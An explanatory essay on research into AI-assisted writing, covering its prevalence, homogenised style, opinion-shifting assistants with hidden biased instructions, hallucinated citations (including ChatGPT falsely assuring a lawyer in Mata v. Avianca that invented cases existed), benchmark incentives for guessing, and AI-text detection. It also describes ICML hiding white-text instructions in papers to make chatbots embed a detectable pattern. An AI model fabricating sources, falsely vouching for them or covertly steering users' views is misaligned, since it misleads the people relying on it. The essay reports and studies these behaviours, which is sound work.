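Someone who mostly visits well-known sites will see less of this text than the average suggests. The estimated share is 27.5% for pages on the least connected sites, which mostly belong to small businesses, local groups and individuals, and 11.6% for pages on the most connected. It is 29.5% for .com addresses and about 6% for American government and university addresses. The share for pages in English is nearly twice that for pages in other languages.

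Academic authors also use AI to write, but few disclose it. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura (2026), in *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects*, classed about 20% of the 2026 project summaries in a large Japanese research grant scheme as AI-generated. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles from a medical journal that requires authors to disclose AI use. It flagged 195 articles, only six of which included a disclosure.

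None of these methods can distinguish between text that a model wrote from scratch and a person's text that a model polished, and Visokay and colleagues count both. The word method misses machine text that people have edited heavily, so the levelling-off in 2023 could mean that use had stopped growing or that it had become harder to detect. The method could also overcount, because some research has found that people are picking up phrases common in chatbot output, even in speech. Since the human word frequencies date from before ChatGPT, the formula would count these people's sentences as partly machine-written. The estimates also don't measure whether a text is accurate or worth reading.

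### Do texts become more alike?

If millions of people get ideas and wording from the same few models, their texts may become more alike even as each one improves. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this with short stories. Some writers worked alone, and others could get one idea or five from a language model. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, with the largest gains among the less creative writers. But those stories were more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains but readers as a group get less variety.

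The increase in similarity was about half a standard deviation, estimated roughly from the published standard errors. That is similar to the gain in quality in Noy and Zhang's trial. The increase was small in points because all the stories scored close to 90, which left little room for differences. On this scale, 100 means that two stories have the same numerical representation. Stories by people working alone averaged 89.96, and one AI idea added 0.87 points while five added 0.72.

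Whether stories become more similar may depend on how people use the model. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with ideas from a varied set of AI characters and found no significant rise in similarity. The paper calls this an increase in diversity, but 97 stories are too few to support that claim. For writers with one idea, the data are consistent with anything from a fall in similarity of about 1.5 points to a rise of about half a point. Even that rise would be smaller than the one Doshi and Hauser found.

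Detailed prompts also help when a model writes the whole text. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), average similarity between pieces of AI fiction fell from 0.682 to 0.580 (out of a maximum of 1) when the prompt included an invented author's biography. With basic prompts, newer models did little better than older ones. Most people probably don't include a fictional biography in their prompts, so the results with basic prompts may be closer to everyday use.

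Asking a model only to edit doesn't avoid the problem. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments. The students' own revisions had been small and gone in different directions. The models made larger changes and pushed the essays in the same direction, whichever company had built the model, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion. The study used the companies' smaller, cheaper models, so their strongest ones may do better.

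There is also little evidence on when in the writing process a person's own contribution best preserves variety. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that earlier experiments rarely varied the stage at which people contributed. Taking a plot from ChatGPT and writing the story alone might have quite different effects from inventing the plot and letting ChatGPT write it.

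### Can suggested wording change the writer's mind?

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. With one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and with the other, that it is bad.

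People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that social media is good, and those whose assistant criticised it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explained some of this, since people who wrote quickly followed the assistant more. But the effect persisted among people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

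The researchers then asked participants for their own views. Of those who had written alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, less than half the effect on the posts. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

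A larger study has since found the same thing on other subjects, including the death penalty. In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants' opinions moved towards the AI assistant's position, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that this happened even among people who used none of the suggested text. One of the researchers said in the same article that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

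One explanation is that the suggestions take over the writer's attention. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) interviewed 19 people and analysed 1,291 AI-assisted writing sessions. Much of the writers' work had become reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, which left less room to develop their own ideas. They still felt in full control because they could always change the text.

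It is less certain how far this applies to ChatGPT. The assistants in these experiments suggested words mid-sentence without being asked, while ChatGPT usually writes on request. The researchers had also made the assistants biased on purpose, and they surveyed people soon after they wrote, so the results don't show how long the change lasts. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 issues in Swedish politics without asking them to favour either side. OpenAI's GPT gave mostly neutral or ambivalent answers on 77 issues. Grok and DeepSeek took sides more often, with mostly favourable answers on 50 and 38 issues respectively.

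A neutral model can still change what people argue. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Essays by those who relied on it heavily were nearly 70% more likely to take no side. But these people chose to rely on it, and may have cared less about the question to begin with.

Röttger and colleagues found the opposite shift, with AI versions making writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. The results may differ because Röttger's team always gave the model the writer's position, which it could then state more forcefully, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for an essay on money and happiness is likely to get both sides. Most of Röttger's writers said they wouldn't want AI to make their views look more extreme. But when the researchers warned a new group that this tends to happen, those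 writers edited no more than the earlier ones and chose the AI version just as often.

### Can employers still learn anything from a cover letter?

Before ChatGPT, a cover letter that addressed the details of a job took time and some skill to write, so it suggested that the applicant was interested and capable. If anyone can produce such a letter in seconds, employers can no longer use it to tell strong applicants from weak ones. Noy and Zhang made a related point about companies, whose messages used to show customers that someone had put work and thought into them. In their trial, a person's grade on the first task was a much poorer guide to their grade on the second once ChatGPT was available, which hints at the problem for employers.

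Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an AI cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term jobs. In April 2023 the site introduced the tool, which was built to write a cover letter for a given job at one click. Only members on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The economists analysed 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023, and measured how closely each letter matched the wording of the job post.

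The tool made cover letters match job posts much more closely, especially for people whose earlier letters had been generic. But the correlation between how well a letter matched the post and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. The fall appeared within a month and also affected letters people had written themselves, since employers couldn't tell these from letters written with the tool. It was larger among employers who had hired on the site recently, perhaps because they noticed the change sooner.

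Employers relied more on evidence that is harder to fake. The correlation between replies and an applicant's reputation score, which is based on past work on the site, rose by 22%. This probably helps established workers and makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job. Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of people hired or in their pay, though they call this result preliminary.

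The evidence that the tool changed the letters is fairly strong, because it compares members who could use it with members who couldn't. The evidence that letters lost value comes from comparing the whole site before and after April 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier, so some of the fall may be due to ChatGPT rather than the site's own tool. Cui and colleagues note that Galdin and Silbert, who measured the match differently, found a similar decline on the same website.

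Spending more time on a draft may still improve an applicant's chances. Most people sent the tool's letter with little or no editing. When the same person spent one standard deviation longer than usual on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference on a site where fewer than one in 200 of these applications led to an offer. But people may also spend longer on applications for the jobs that suit them best.

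Readers make similar guesses about writers outside hiring. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, the odds that readers would place a writer in a higher education bracket were about five times greater for the AI version of a paragraph than for the writer's own. The biggest changes came where the original was weakest. Writers who seemed unsure of themselves in their own text gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence on a 100-point scale, while those who already seemed confident gained 2.6.

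Help with writing doesn't always leave employers worse informed. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wiles and others in which job seekers were more likely to find work if they got writing assistance that did not generate text for them, and their employers were no less satisfied. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Cowgill and others in which generative AI made it harder to pick out the better candidates. The results may differ because correcting someone's mistakes can make their abilities easier to see, while writing the whole letter for them hides how well they would have written it.

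## How often does ChatGPT make things up?

Nobody checked the texts in Noy and Zhang's writing trial for accuracy. How often a model produces false statements depends on the version, the question and what the researcher counts as an error, so no single rate applies to every case. The clearest early evidence comes from references, because researchers can check definitively whether a cited work exists.

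### Invented references in 2023

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and the $20-a-month version, which ran on GPT-4, for short literature reviews on 42 subjects. These included the health effects of e-cigarettes and the original purpose of Stonehenge. They then looked for all 636 references in library databases, search engines and journals' websites. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references were to works that did not exist, compared with 18% of GPT-4's.

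Many of the references to real works had a wrong year, page number or other error that could stop a reader from finding them. About 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were real and free of such errors. Six earlier studies, nearly all in medicine, had checked a total of 732 references and found that 51% were invented, with rates from 17% to 94%.

These percentages don't measure what share of ChatGPT's statements in general were false. References are unusually hard for a language model to get right, and court cases are hard for the same reasons.

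### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused this limit. Judge Castel described what happened next in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023).

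Schwartz normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and it agreed in general terms but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT supplied them, but six of the decisions he used were invented.

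One of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named three real appeal judges and had a volume and page number that belonged to a different case. It began as a claim over the death of a George Varghese but became a claim by an Anish Varghese, whom the airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document without reading any of the cases and filed it on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases. The court couldn't find them either and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. On 25 April they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated.

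Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, it said they were real too. He gave the court conflicting accounts of this exchange, saying in one that ChatGPT had assured him its sources were reliable, and in the other that its answers had confirmed his suspicion that they weren't.

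On 22 June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had falsely named as an author. He saw nothing improper in lawyers using a reliable AI tool. But he found that the two had acted in bad faith, partly because they made misleading statements and stood by the cases after others questioned them.

### Rare facts

ChatGPT had no web search, so it couldn't look up *Varghese* when Schwartz asked about it. It generated its answer the same way it had generated the case.

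A language model can learn spelling from millions of examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

An earlier paper, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), linked errors of this kind to facts that appear only once in the training data. Suppose the data mention birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The chance that the next birthday belongs to someone missing from the data is then about 200 in 1,000, or 20%, by a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing. The model can only guess those birthdays, and a guess is right about one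 time in 365. So a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to other errors by comparing two tasks, writing true statements and telling true statements from false ones. If a model wrote only true statements, one could use the probabilities it assigns to sort true from false, so writing can't be the easier task. With some small corrections left out, they proved that

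share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged.

The second share is measured on an even mix of true and false statements. For birthdays the model has never seen, sorting true from false is guesswork, so half the answers are wrong. Doubling that gives 100%, so nearly every such birthday the model writes will be wrong. The result assumes that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that statements it gives a 70% probability are true 70% of the time. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid errors but be useless at predicting text.

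A paper's subject doesn't determine its page numbers. Walters and Wilder found that when ChatGPT cited real works, the details it most often got wrong were years, volumes and page numbers. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they were more likely to invent references to little-known works than to famous ones. *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations*, by the economist Buchanan, reported a higher share of false references on niche topics.

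Walters and Wilder suggested another possible cause, that ChatGPT tries to copy references exactly and sometimes fails to recognise them. They reasoned that if it only predicted text, all its references should be wrong. But prediction alone can reproduce a title that appears often enough in the training data, so the rarity of some works in that data seems the simpler explanation for the mixture of real and invented ones.

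### Why later training doesn't stop the guessing

Developers use later training partly to reduce false statements, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how the field grades them. Most benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

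If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × penalty.

With no penalty this is simply *p*. Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday beats "I don't know", which scores zero. With a penalty of 3 points the expected score is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, which is above zero only if *p* is above 75%. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, so a 90% threshold needs a penalty of 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

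Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. For the other 40, one answers "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 10 right. Without a penalty, the guesser scores 70 points and the other 60, despite the guesser's 30 false answers. With a penalty of 3 points for each false answer, the guesser scores 70 − 90 = −20, while the other still scores 60. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state such a penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

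The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. The paper reports no experiment in which false answers became rarer after a developer changed the scoring. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, and a company can penalise errors in its own training however public benchmarks score them.

Human ratings can also reward confident guesses, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out, and models tend to overestimate their chance of being right. This overconfidence would make the proposed penalties for wrong answers less effective. If a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 3, a model that was 90% confident in answers that were right only 60% of the time would keep guessing and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Training with penalties might also correct the overconfidence, but that would need testing.

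Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though few people would want it as a general-purpose chatbot.

### What search fixes, and what it doesn't

Web search helps with rare facts because the model can take a birthday or a title from a page it retrieves. But the model can still guess when the search finds nothing useful. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models with web access still invented references.

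Search also makes ChatGPT more likely to give a working link to a page that doesn't support its claim. The legal equivalent is citing a real case for a point it doesn't support. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that a free lookup tool can catch invented cases, but finding misused ones requires careful reading.

Recent tests give very different error rates, largely because they count different things. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* used questions based on orthopaedic guidelines. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a 2025 study of legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026), from The AI Downside, a website that collects criticisms of AI, reports on Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers with links.

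| Test | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 on orthopaedics | Cited work does not exist | 7.1% of 2,736 references |
| 13 models in *GhostCite* | Cited work does not exist | 14% to 95%, depending on the model |
| Legal research tools | Hallucination in the answer | 17% to 33% |
| Perplexity on technology companies | Page won't open or contains none of the figures cited | 34.7% of 1,826 links |

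The first row is the most relevant to ordinary users because the researchers used the default version of ChatGPT. Although 7.1% is far below the 55% of 2023, fewer than half of the references were correct in every detail. An earlier study of a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, found 7.9% on similar questions, so any improvement between those two was slight. In *GhostCite*, the rate reached almost 99% for works from 2025, perhaps because the models had seen few of them in training. The Perplexity figure may include pages that were merely offline or blocked the checkers. Models released since then may have lower rates.

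A link can also lead to a page that a language model wrote. Visokay and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of web pages now contain some machine-written text. The AI Downside describes an audit that found a network of 215,128 machine-made "best software" pages, which had become the third-largest source for Perplexity's product recommendations.

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated what happens when a model retrieves its own writing. In one version, they took the web pages used for a real chatbot answer and had a model answer the same question from them ten times. They then turned one answer into an article, replaced one of the original pages with it and repeated the process. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time, and it cited its own articles more often than other pages of similar quality. Without such articles,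 the answers stayed varied.

Druck and Smith, who work for a marketing firm, chose questions with no single right answer, such as who the best video streamers are. They therefore measured a loss of variety rather than a rise in false statements. They also added no new human writing during the simulations, which probably made the collapse faster than it would be on the real web.

### Court filings

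After the Mata case became news, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the publicity would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake, a view he later considered naive (Willison, 2025). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. It had 129 cases from 12 countries in spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

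Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 involving licensed lawyers. The people caught had mostly used chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). But a senior prosecutor in England cited an invented case that apparently came from an AI answer in an internet search, according to a Guardian report of November 2026 quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

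New cases have started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had found 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, a little over halfway through. He told Robert that the fall was largely due to better models and tools, and that there weren't that many cases, all things considered. I think the fall is probably real, but the latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, and judges may no longer bother to write about every invented case.

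Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't show how common hallucinated material is in court filings. It generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so it leaves out inventions that nobody noticed. It also doesn't count filings that had no errors.

### Scientific papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in large databases and then on Google Scholar. Some real works fail such a search because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases, so the researchers took the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. This method estimates how many references are hallucinated across the whole collection, but it doesn't identify which ones are fake.

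By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in a sample of published, mostly biomedical papers and 1.91% in preprints (papers posted before peer review) from the social sciences, law and humanities. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025 across the audit's four collections, assuming the trend up to August continued. *GhostCite* scanned 2.2 million references in papers from leading AI and security conferences and flagged 2,530 as suspect, about one in 870.

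These rates are far lower than those for references taken straight from a model, so most authors either find their own sources or remove the fakes. The remaining fakes are easy to miss because there are only one or two in an otherwise ordinary paper. On the main preprint site for physics and computing, an estimated 78.8% of invented references got past the moderators. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals, 85.3% of the invented references were still there after peer review.

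### Why people don't check

Readers have little reason to be suspicious of fluent text. People often judge a source by its spelling, layout and level of detail, and a language model can get all of these right even when its facts are wrong. For example, only 2% of the invented journal articles that Walters and Wilder found named a journal that didn't exist.

People also expect software to be reliable. Walters and Wilder point out that researchers don't recalculate a statistics program's output by hand. Schwartz looked for *Varghese* and couldn't find it, but he told the court that he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to access and "never thought it could be made up."

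Asking the chatbot to check itself is quick but unreliable. In *GhostCite*, models judging whether references were valid were right 38% of the time on average, worse than a coin toss. A proper check takes time and can seem like someone else's job. LoDuca read Schwartz's document only for style because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Even the lawyers defending the two men listed three of the fake cases in the first version of their brief, though they soon corrected it.

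Lawyers and scientists can check ChatGPT's answers against databases, but a student given a wrong explanation or a person in crisis given bad advice may have no comparable way to check.

Better models can make spot checks less useful. If 55% of references are invented and the errors are independent, a user who checks two has an 80% chance of finding a fake and learning to distrust the rest. If 7% are invented, the chance is about 14%, and the user would have to check ten for a better than even chance.

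## Can anyone tell whether ChatGPT wrote a text?

A teacher can look up a suspicious reference, but most machine-written text contains nothing so easy to check. AI detectors analyse the wording. The best ones in 2026 identify nearly everything a model writes from a plain prompt and rarely flag a person's unaided writing. They miss more when the model imitates a particular writer, and they can't reliably distinguish text a model wrote from a person's draft that a model polished.

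### Measuring how predictable the words are

A chatbot usually picks likely tokens, so its text tends to be predictable to other language models. One kind of detector uses this predictability in three steps.

1. It runs the text through a language model and notes the probability the model gave to each token that actually comes next.
2. It combines the probabilities into a single number, the perplexity, which is low for predictable text.
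3. It flags the text if the perplexity falls below a chosen threshold.

For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = (1 / product of the *n* probabilities)^(1/*n*).

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the product of those probabilities is 1/64. The perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8, which means the text was as predictable as if the model had faced 2.8 equally likely options for each token. Four less expected tokens, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.5 and 0.01, give a perplexity of about 18.

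Some detectors also measure how much the predictability varies through the text, which they call burstiness. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero describes its method in these terms. The weakness of this approach is that people also write predictable text, especially when they use common words and simple sentences.

### Training a classifier

A classifier learns to tell human writing from machine writing by training on examples of each. OpenAI made the examples for its 2023 classifier by collecting texts by people, splitting each into a prompt and a response, and having various language models respond to the same prompts. Because the paired responses were on the same topic, the classifier had to learn from the wording and not the subject.

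The result is a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the program flags a text. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more undetected machine-written texts. Classifiers can also give wrong results with high confidence when a text is unlike their training examples. To reduce such errors, Pangram, another commercial detector, is also trained on human texts that resemble machine writing.

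### Watermarking

A watermark is a pattern that the model's maker builds into the choice of words. It isn't metadata or a hidden character, as ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a law firm's guide, explains, so copying and pasting doesn't remove it. A simple version works like this:

1. Before picking each token, the program uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into two halves. The division looks random and changes with every token.
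2. It slightly raises the probability of the tokens in one half, the favoured half, and then picks as usual.
3. Later, anyone with the key can repeat the divisions and count how many tokens came from the favoured half.

A person who doesn't know the key will pick favoured tokens about half the time. In 200 tokens that makes about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 or more is over four standard deviations above that average and would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 texts. But 13 or more favoured tokens out of 20, the same proportion, would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Watermarks therefore work poorly in short texts. They also work poorly where only one word will do, because the program can't choose a favoured token instead.

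Normally, only the company running the model can add a watermark, because it controls how the model picks tokens. It also holds the key, so a teacher can't test for the watermark unless the company provides a way. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial exception. ICML, a machine learning conference, hid white text in the papers it sent to reviewers, instructing any chatbot given the file to include a covert pattern that the organisers could test for. This only works if the chatbot follows the instructions and the reviewer doesn't notice them.

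European Union rules have required AI companies to make their models' text detectable since 2 August 2026, except for very short text, according to Information Age. Google already watermarks most text from its models with SynthID, and Anthropic chose a version of it for Claude. Claude's watermark doesn't record who the user is or what they asked, InfoQ (2026) reports.

OpenAI has been slower. It built a text watermark years ago but never released it, according to MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026). On 5 October 2026 it announced text watermarking for ChatGPT in the EU, but TIMEWELL (2026), a company column updated a month later, could not confirm that it had reached users. Claude's detector was still in private preview. So most teachers who suspect a student used ChatGPT have no watermark to test for yet. Even a positive test would not show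 that the student had asked for a whole essay, because a model that only proofreads a draft may also leave a watermark.

### The detectors of 2023

OpenAI released its classifier for detecting AI-written text on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the classifier caught 26% of the machine-written texts in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. It was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and OpenAI warned people not to base decisions mainly on it. On 20 July the company withdrew it because of its low accuracy.

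Other detectors also missed many texts written by ChatGPT. *AI for scientific integrity*, a review, describes a 2023 study of ChatGPT's answers to questions from 32 university courses. GPTZero missed 32% of the answers and OpenAI's classifier missed 49%. After a paraphrasing tool reworded the answers, GPTZero missed 95% and OpenAI's classifier missed 98%.

In April 2023 Turnitin, a company whose plagiarism checker many universities used, added an AI detector and put its false positive rate at 1%. Vanderbilt University (2023) calculated that at this rate the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university had submitted in 2022, when hardly any students could have used ChatGPT. Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin gave no detailed account of how the detector worked, and switched it off in August. The University of Alabama dropped the detector the same month,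 in large part because such tools are fallible (*Known Issue*, 2023). Baylor University let the feature lapse at the end of the year because of doubts about its accuracy (*Turnitin AI Expiration*).

Some writers were far more likely than others to have their work wrongly flagged as AI-written. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one.

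Liang and colleagues suspected that the detectors were reacting to low perplexity, since people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words. To test this, they had ChatGPT change the word choices in the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's. The average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%, so students writing in a second language could have lowered their risk of a false accusation by letting ChatGPT rewrite their work. When ChatGPT simplified the wording of the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

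The rewriting experiment is good evidence that simple wording caused many of the flags. The 61% is less reliable as a general rate, because the samples were small, the two groups wrote different kinds of essays, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Turnitin replied that its own detector treated native and non-native writers differently only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

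### What the best detectors can do now

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and a free one, RoBERTa, which was trained on GPT-2's output. They collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including news, novels, blogs, reviews and résumés, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. The table shows the results when each detector flagged any text it scored at 0.5 or higher out of 1.

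| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa missed little machine text only because it flagged almost everything. The same threshold can also be stricter on one detector than on another, so Jabarian and Imas suggest that a school first choose the maximum false positive rate it will accept. It can then adjust each detector to stay below that limit and compare how much machine text each one misses. With a limit of 0.5%, only Pangram still performed well.

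In June 2026 Epoch AI tested newer versions of the same three commercial detectors. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before ChatGPT's release. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in that author's style. Each model then wrote another piece on the same topic from a plain prompt such as "Write a short story about a lost dog".

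| Type of text and error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Machine, plain prompt, missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Machine, imitating an author, missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |

The detectors missed imitations of scientific writing most often, 24% to 29% of the time. Imitation takes little skill, and a student could presumably try it with five old essays. Epoch AI didn't test that, or texts edited by hand or with a paraphrasing tool.

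Finding no errors in 495 passages doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human texts would have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 495 of them. At Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers a year, 0.6% would mean 450 wrong flags. The true rate may be much lower, but showing that would take a larger sample.

### Non-native writers, tested again

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on a larger sample of essays, from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. About half the applications were from before applicants could have used ChatGPT. In those years, GPTZero confidently labelled 0.1–0.3% of essays as AI-written, and Pangram labelled at most 0.1%. The researchers found no sign that these errors were more common for international applicants or for people who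 had taken an English test.

These applicants were well educated and had probably polished their essays, so the result may not hold for someone still learning English. The rates also depend on whether a "mixed" label, which both detectors can give to a text they judge partly machine-written, counts as a flag. If it does, 6–12% of the pre-ChatGPT applicants, depending on the year, had at least one essay wrongly flagged by Pangram. Each applicant had submitted at least five essays, so Pangram had at least five chances to make an error.

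The old bias may persist in free detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available ones on more than 100,000 documents that non-native writers had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT was released. Most were academic papers and application essays. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Four detectors that relied on simple measures of predictability flagged almost every document, while one called Binoculars flagged almost none. Park and colleagues used the same threshold for all 13, so some might have done better with a different one. They also had no native writers for comparison. Still, a teacher who pastes an essay into an unfamiliar free detector can't assume that it performs like Pangram.

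### Drafts that a model has edited

Many people write their own draft and ask a chatbot to improve it, which some schools and journals allow. To test how detectors handle such text, Saha and colleagues had language models correct the grammar and flow of scientists' reviews of papers from 2017 or earlier, without changing the content. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-written, compared with 0% of the originals, and GPTZero labelled 3.4%, compared with 1%. GPTZero labelled most of the other polished reviews "mixed", while Pangram labelled about three quarters "human".

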